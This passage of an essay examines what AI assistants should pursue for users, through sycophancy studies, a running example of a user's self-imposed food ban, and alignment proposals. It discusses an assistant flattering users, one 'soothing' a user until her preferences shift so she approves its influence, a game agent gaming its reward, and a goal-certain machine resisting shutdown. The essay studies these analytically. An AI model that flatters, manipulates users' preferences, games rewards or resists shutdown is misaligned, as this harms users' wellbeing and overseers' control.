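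People also chose after only three short exchanges with each assistant, so they could not know what longer use would be like. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, the researchers randomly assigned some to each kind of assistant and others to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, the group with the flattering assistant was nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This group also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower than the group with the neutral assistant did (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests they were less satisfied because they now felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people they knew.

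A shorter study points to how this might happen. Compared with people who had a single conversation with the neutral assistant, those who had one with the flattering assistant expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough.

The time horizon is the main weakness in the 54.6% as evidence of people's interests, and its seriousness depends on the size of the later effects, which were small. Other benefits could easily outweigh a fall of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. One could also argue that people got what they chose, since users of the flattering assistant continued to feel better understood, and better after each conversation, than users of the neutral one. The researchers also found no difference in how well people felt understood by other humans. However, they had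 chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, and they did not measure how those decisions turned out. Three weeks may be too short to see the worst effects, or the effects may level off.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering people a choice of personalities is unlikely to be enough, because so many will choose the flattering one. This assumes that choosing it is bad for them. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied were coping with trauma or isolation and deliberately looked for affirmation, which a few of them may not have been able to get elsewhere. Nearly half of the 500 people chose a different assistant, and by their own standards they would be worse off if a company gave everyone the one the majority preferred.

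### When use changes the preference

Using an assistant can also change what a person wants from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other.

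People rated the chatbot's support above the stranger's only if they had chosen the chatbot. Yet an AI grader found the chatbot's messages just as empathic when they were written to people who had wanted a human. The difference in ratings therefore seems to have come from the people themselves. Most people who rate a chatbot have chosen to use one, so the preference data they provide may accurately record how well it suits them and still be a poor guide to how well it would suit anyone else.

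After the conversation, the researchers asked whom people would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 70.1% chose a chatbot, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to the chatbot made people more likely to choose one even if they had originally wanted a human.

A five-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor substitute for one with a friend, but the researchers found a similar shift in a longer trial they ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. When asked whom they would choose for discussing personal issues, people could pick both AI and a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The randomly assigned conversation topics made a large difference.

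| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

These preferences may not meet the condition of being independent of the system. Using ChatGPT may be part of the reason people want to confide in it, and part of the reason they rate it as they do.

But experience can change a preference by correcting it. People who wanted to talk to a human expected little emotional support from a chatbot, but those who then talked to one found it more supportive than they had expected. This resembles Sobel and the pineapple more than Bob and the conspiracy theories. Preferences also shifted the other way. People who had wanted a chatbot but talked to a stranger became more willing to choose a human, and strangers turned out to be less judgmental than people had feared. A defender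 of user choice can therefore say that both groups had simply learned something, and that their later preferences are better evidence than their earlier ones.

Shi and colleagues' results do not show whether the change was learning or something more like a habit. The researchers recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to, and did not test whether people who confided in AI were better off for it. Many participants in the longer trial dropped out or used ChatGPT too little to be counted. Even if the change was purely learning, a chatbot can answer at any hour, so people have many more chances to learn that they like it than to learn that strangers are kinder than they thought.

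This complicates OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If Rosa rates answer A a month later, her rating will be better informed, because she will know how her brother took the letter. But it may also be less independent of the assistant, if she has spent that month confiding in it and come to judge its answers by the standards it has taught her. Shi and colleagues could detect the shift because they asked participants what they wanted both before and after the trial, and randomly varied what participants talked about. A company's log of thumbs-up ratings usually has no such baseline, because it begins only after people have started using the product.

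## What an AI system should pursue on a person's behalf

With better data, a company would know more about what its users want and when, but it still wouldn't know what an assistant should do for someone who wants one thing in January and the opposite in February. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who told her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asked it for some.

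Suppose Alice used to order a burger most Thursdays, but her doctor warned her about her blood sugar and she asked her AI assistant to refuse any more burger orders. Three weeks later, after a miserable day at work, she asks it to order one. Her neighbour Beth, who has the same blood sugar and the same habits, asks her own assistant for the same burger that evening, but she has never asked it to refuse her anything.

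### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might try to follow.

| Target | What the assistant does about Alice's burger |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Orders or refuses, depending on which instruction takes priority |
| Expressed intentions: what she means it to do | Refuses, if she imposed the ban with evenings like this in mind |
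| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Orders |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | Orders, unless her test results would put her off |
| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Weighs her blood sugar against her enjoyment and independence |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | Probably orders, since her dinner harms nobody else |

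People usually complain that machines follow instructions too literally. Gabriel mentions an artificial agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever collecting points and never finished the race. A literal assistant might refuse to order a birthday cake for Alice's niece because of Alice's ban. But even an assistant with common sense would have to handle conflicting instructions. If the latest instruction always takes priority, Alice can't impose a ban, and if the earliest always does, she can never lift one.

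Following Alice's intentions solves the cake problem but may not solve the burger problem because, as Gabriel notes, intentions usually belong to plans that people fill in as they go. She probably meant the ban to apply on bad days, but she may never have considered what would count as changing her mind.

Revealed preferences are useful because a system can observe behaviour and respond without waiting for instructions. But Alice and Beth buy the same food, and only Alice asked for help resisting it. An assistant that went only by their purchases would treat them alike. If we also count the ban as behaviour, Alice's behaviour reveals two conflicting preferences.

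An assistant that followed Alice's informed preferences could correct a mistake, such as forgetting how bad her test results were. But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a harmful one. Alice might vividly picture the consequences of eating the burger and still want it.

Gabriel sees much merit in an assistant that serves people's interests. He thinks that people disagree less about well-being than philosophers' theories suggest, since most accept that it includes health, nutrition, autonomy and relationships. People do agree on that list, but it doesn't help much on Thursday, when nutrition and autonomy conflict. The burger is also just as bad for Beth, so concern for her blood sugar gives her assistant the same reason to refuse, yet hardly anyone would think that it should.

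Gabriel favours values, partly because they can combine the other targets. An assistant could follow people's directions within moral limits, such as Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. This explains why an assistant shouldn't help someone steal, even if stealing is in his interest. Gabriel thinks whoever chooses the principles should look for ones that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory. This approach seems right for conflicts between people. Where only Alice is affected, a fair principle would probably leave the decision to her, but she has decided both ways.

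### Serving preferences while uncertain what they are

Stuart Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should learn about them mainly from what people do. His best argument is that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, because their reaching for the switch suggests that it is doing something they don't want. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop them, because it could no longer achieve the goal once it was off.

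Uncertainty about what a person prefers also gives a machine a reason to ask. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she prefers the burger, all things considered. Acting correctly is worth 10, acting wrongly is worth −10, and asking subtracts 1 because it annoys her. If the assistant orders the burger without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks and does what she says, and her answers are right 80% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, so it should ask. If her answers are right only 65% of the time, the expected value of asking is 2, the same as ordering without asking.

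This calculation assumes that there is a fact about what Alice prefers all things considered, and there may not be one. She wanted the ban three weeks ago and wants the burger now, and the assistant may know both. Carroll and colleagues find that the conflict remains even in a model where the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the changes themselves, not from anyone's ignorance.

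Russell could reply that the assistant should also be uncertain about which of Alice's preferences matters more. But it is hard to see how observing her could reduce that uncertainty. Her order would normally be evidence that the ban no longer suits her, but when she imposed the ban, she told the assistant to expect such orders and ignore them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". By this he meant roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The system would act where these wishes agreed. Yudkowsky was thinking of a system that could reshape the world, but we can apply the same idea to one person.

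The idea is attractive because designers don't have to write their own values into the system or preserve the values of their time. Such a system built in 1700 might have outgrown the prejudices of that period.

For Alice, extrapolation seems to favour the ban, because she presumably wishes she didn't want a burger after a bad day. But the man whose strict upbringing taught him to be ashamed of dancing also wishes he didn't want to dance. A system that served the person he wishes he were would stop him dancing, unless knowing more would cure his shame.

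The objections to ideal advisors from an earlier section apply here too, since a greatly improved Alice may want things that would do the actual Alice no good. Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a "privileged reward", so someone has to know which evaluations are correct, and a person may never be able to reach the state of mind she aspires to. Tan and colleagues add that it is unclear how to put such an abstract ideal into practice.

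A modest version would be easier to use. The assistant could consider what Alice would want after a night's sleep and a look at her test results. This avoids most of the objections, but it is hardly different from following her informed preferences.

### The norms of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for an AI system, because people form them from their values and reasons, and form different ones in different settings. They propose that the system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A system that only books flights should do what a good travel agent does, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

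On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows someone's preferences, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It understands that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from doing harm and would refuse to do it for him.

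This approach easily explains the difference between Alice and Beth, which several of Gabriel's targets don't. Only Alice gave her assistant an extra job. Human roles work the same way. A waiter should bring Alice the burger without comment, but a dietitian she has hired should at least say something, even though the burger is equally bad for her either way.

Tan and colleagues' ideal still doesn't determine what the assistant should do on Thursday evening, when respecting Alice's autonomy seems to require ordering the burger and respecting her values seems to require refusing. They don't claim to have a complete account of good assistance, and think society will have to work one out collectively. An agreed rule might be enough without one. Lawyers have rules about what to do when a client changes her instructions, and they follow them without a theory of what is good for her.

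The assistant would have to find out whether Alice has lapsed or changed her mind. Tan and colleagues point out that appealing to informed preferences helps when people learn something new, but not when their values change without new information. Alice may have thought it over and decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live as long as possible. The ban would then have lost much of its authority, but the order on her phone would look the same as if she had lapsed.

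### Recording reasons as well as rankings

The approaches so far need some way to represent what Alice cares about. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They searched for papers citing four influential ones, three of which are about training on human feedback, so their sample may exaggerate how common this is.

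In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ranking leaves out too much. If someone puts her career above her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why a person values something and how it relates to her other values. They don't say which values people should have, and compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains how people speak but not what they say.

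One method, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, treats a person's values as the things she pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. A chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. On reflection, they turned out to care about things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would make a person wiser if she followed them in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

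People can find a process fair even if it describes their values incorrectly. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell a user's own views from suggestions she has merely accepted. They raise this as an objection to other methods, but it seems to apply to chatbot interviews too.

Still, their approach would help Alice's assistant ask the better question of why she wants to be healthy. If she wants energy for weekend hikes, a single burger won't matter much, but eating four a week will. The assistant could help her with the overall pattern without arguing about every meal.

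It might take the ban too seriously. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values, such as love and responsibility, from "other signals", including tastes, passing fads and addictions. Alice's concern for her health would presumably count as a value and her liking for burgers as a taste. But hedonists and most preference theorists think satisfying one's tastes is part of what makes a life go well, and a burger after a miserable day may do her good. Edelman and colleagues recognise that an assistant that tries to infer someone's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto her, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

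### Written principles

Developers also describe good behaviour in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text doesn't determine how its principles fit together. In their example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant that follows the principle "be helpful to users" might give him the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the concepts and leave the answers to him. If something goes wrong and the developer adds "but be safe", nobody can predict how the new principle will interact with the old ones.

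Alice's assistant could likewise decide that being helpful means ordering the burger, refusing to order it, or reminding her of the ban and then ordering it. The objection is strongest against short principles. A longer document can explain how much weight to give a user's long-term interests, or when relying on an assistant is bad for her. A capable model may then apply the explanation sensibly to cases the document's writers never considered. But developers can't prove in advance that the model will do this, and users affected by the document may have had no part in writing it.

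### Approval at the end

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the claim that an assistant Alice uses every day will inevitably influence what she wants. It therefore proposes that a system should try to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within limits on how it may change her. One of the limits is reflective endorsement. A course of interaction is allowed only if

regret about the course, judged by Alice as she is at its end < a set tolerance

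Alice's regret is high if she would later prefer another course that was readily available. The paper argues that people often regret things they wanted at the time and come to approve of things that felt burdensome. An assistant could therefore annoy Alice a little if she would later be grateful. The test also requires her to compare what happened with an alternative, so being glad about how things turned out is not enough.

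The assistant could produce the approval by soothing Alice until she stops caring about her health, as Carroll and colleagues imagined. Suppose we measure regret and concern for health from 0 to 10, set the tolerance for regret at 2, and start Alice's concern at 8. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the assistant does for a year | Alice's concern for her health at the end | Her regret at the end |
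|---|---|---|
| Refuses every unhealthy order | 8 | 4 |
| Reminds her of the ban, then does as she says | 7 | 1 |
| Soothes her until she stops worrying | 2 | 0 |

Refusing fails the test, while the other two pass, soothing most easily. Telling her afterwards what the assistant had done might make no difference, because she approves of its influence in Carroll and colleagues' story.

*Constructive Alignment* has four other constraints, and one of them, "inner coherence", makes the problem worse. It limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The paper suggests reducing this conflict by adjusting goals to fit deeper commitments. But the constraint measures only the amount of conflict, so Alice can also satisfy it by giving up her commitment to health.

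The other three give some protection. Under "epistemic integrity", the assistant may not act in ways that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences, so it can't falsely tell her that her blood sugar is fine. It could still soothe her with true statements, such as that one burger does little harm. Under "empowerment", the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

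"Bounded influence" is the most direct safeguard. It limits how far Alice's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, both at any one time and in total. Suppose her concern for her health would have stayed at 8 without the assistant, and soothing lowers it by 0.5 a week. After ten weeks the gap is 5 points, and the weekly gaps (0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on) add up to 27.5. If the limit on the total were 10, the assistant would have to stop before the sixth week, when the total would reach 10.5.

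However, this constraint measures how far her preferences move, not whether the change is good for her. A coach who raised a careless person's concern from 3 to 8 would break the same limit. The paper partly addresses this by allowing different baselines, such as comparison with a human tutor in education. It also acknowledges that comparing a person with how she would have been without the system is inadequate when her existing preferences reflect something like addiction. Someone then has to choose another baseline, and that choice largely determines which changes count as undue influence. The paper deliberately leaves open the baseline, the limits and how to measure preferences.

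*Constructive Alignment* offers some protection against manufactured endorsement, but through its other constraints rather than the endorsement itself. It mentions a variation that might do better, requiring approval throughout a period instead of only at its end. Alice would probably have objected in the first week if she had known where the soothing was leading.

### Paternalism by an assistant

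An assistant that refuses Alice's order overrides her choice for her own good. This is paternalism, but a mild kind, because she had asked the assistant to refuse. Even Dworkin, who argued that forcing people to live better lives is self-defeating, accepted paternalism that helps them get what they already want. Refusing Beth would be much harder to defend. Alice is now trying to withdraw her permission, though, and there are several reasons to hesitate before ignoring her.

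One is that the assistant may have misunderstood the situation. Suppose Alice's health problem was an eating disorder. The ban might then have been a symptom, and ordering a burger might have been a sign of recovery. A friend would probably notice that she had lost weight, but an assistant that sees only her messages and orders might enforce the ban and so help keep her ill.

The developer has interests too. Carroll and colleagues note that companies build AI systems under strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being. If the developer earns a commission on restaurant orders, it gains by soothing Alice, and if it sells a diet programme, it gains by refusing her. Either way, it can say that it is acting for her good. Edelman and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could negotiate on behalf of thousands of users and pay the developer according to how much it improves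 their lives, as judged by their own values. This would improve the developer's incentives but also give it a reason to influence the measurements, since a soothed Alice would report that she was doing very well. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to such manipulation among the unsolved problems.

Finally, a developer's policy may apply to millions of people. Suppose a million users impose a ban like Alice's and later try to break it. For 700,000 of them this is a lapse they will regret, while the other 300,000 have really changed their minds. If wrongly overruling someone is three times as bad as bringing her a meal she regrets, always refusing does 900,000 units of harm and always ordering does 700,000. Always ordering is then the better policy, even though most of the orders are lapses.

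When a mother misjudges what is good for her daughter, the mistake affects one family, and other mothers will make different mistakes. An AI model may repeat the same mistake with everyone who resembles Alice, and the harm may always fall on the same group, such as people with eating disorders. But always doing what users say is also a single policy applied to everyone, and in this example it fails more than twice as many people as refusing does. The size of the user base is therefore a better argument for letting users choose how firmly their own assistants should hold them to their plans than for obedience in particular.

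### Asking, waiting and undoing

Developers can act on Alice's behalf without first settling on a theory of welfare. Several practical measures would help, though each relies on her judgement at a different time.

| Measure | Whose judgement it relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before acting | Alice on Thursday evening | She may be in just the state that the ban was for |
| Delayed ratings | Alice the next day, or months later | The assistant may have influenced her by then |
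| Advance instructions | Alice when she imposed the ban | They can hold her to a view she has given up |
| Reversible defaults | Alice on Thursday evening, after a small obstacle | A small obstacle may not stop her, and a large one amounts to refusal |

A question is most useful when it separates possibilities that otherwise look the same. The assistant would learn more from asking "Do you want to lift the ban, or just make an exception tonight?" than from asking "Are you sure?" But if it asks every time she orders anything, she will soon answer without thinking.

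Delayed ratings and advance instructions resemble two objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, which judge everything by a person's final and initial preferences respectively, and they have similar faults. An assistant that relied only on later ratings would have a reason to soothe Alice, while one that relied only on the ban might enforce it long after she had good reason to drop it. They work better together, because a disagreement between them is a warning that Alice has changed, either on her own or because of the assistant. The length of the delay also matters. A rating on Friday morning would come after her craving had passed but before the assistant had much time to alter her standards. A rating after a year would reflect the effects on her health, but also a year of the assistant's influence.

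As a reversible default, the assistant might suggest a healthier dinner that she likes, while still letting her order the burger with one tap. If the assistant has guessed wrongly, the harm is small and she can easily correct it. For decisions she can't undo, such as selling a house or sending an angry letter, a delay would protect her more than a suggestion.

Advance instructions are much better if they include a way to undo them. Alice could decide that the ban will expire after three months unless she renews it, or that she can lift it only in the morning. When she first imposes it, the assistant could ask what to do if she later tells it to forget the ban. If she says to make her wait until the next day, it has her permission to refuse the burger on Thursday, and she can still have one on Friday.
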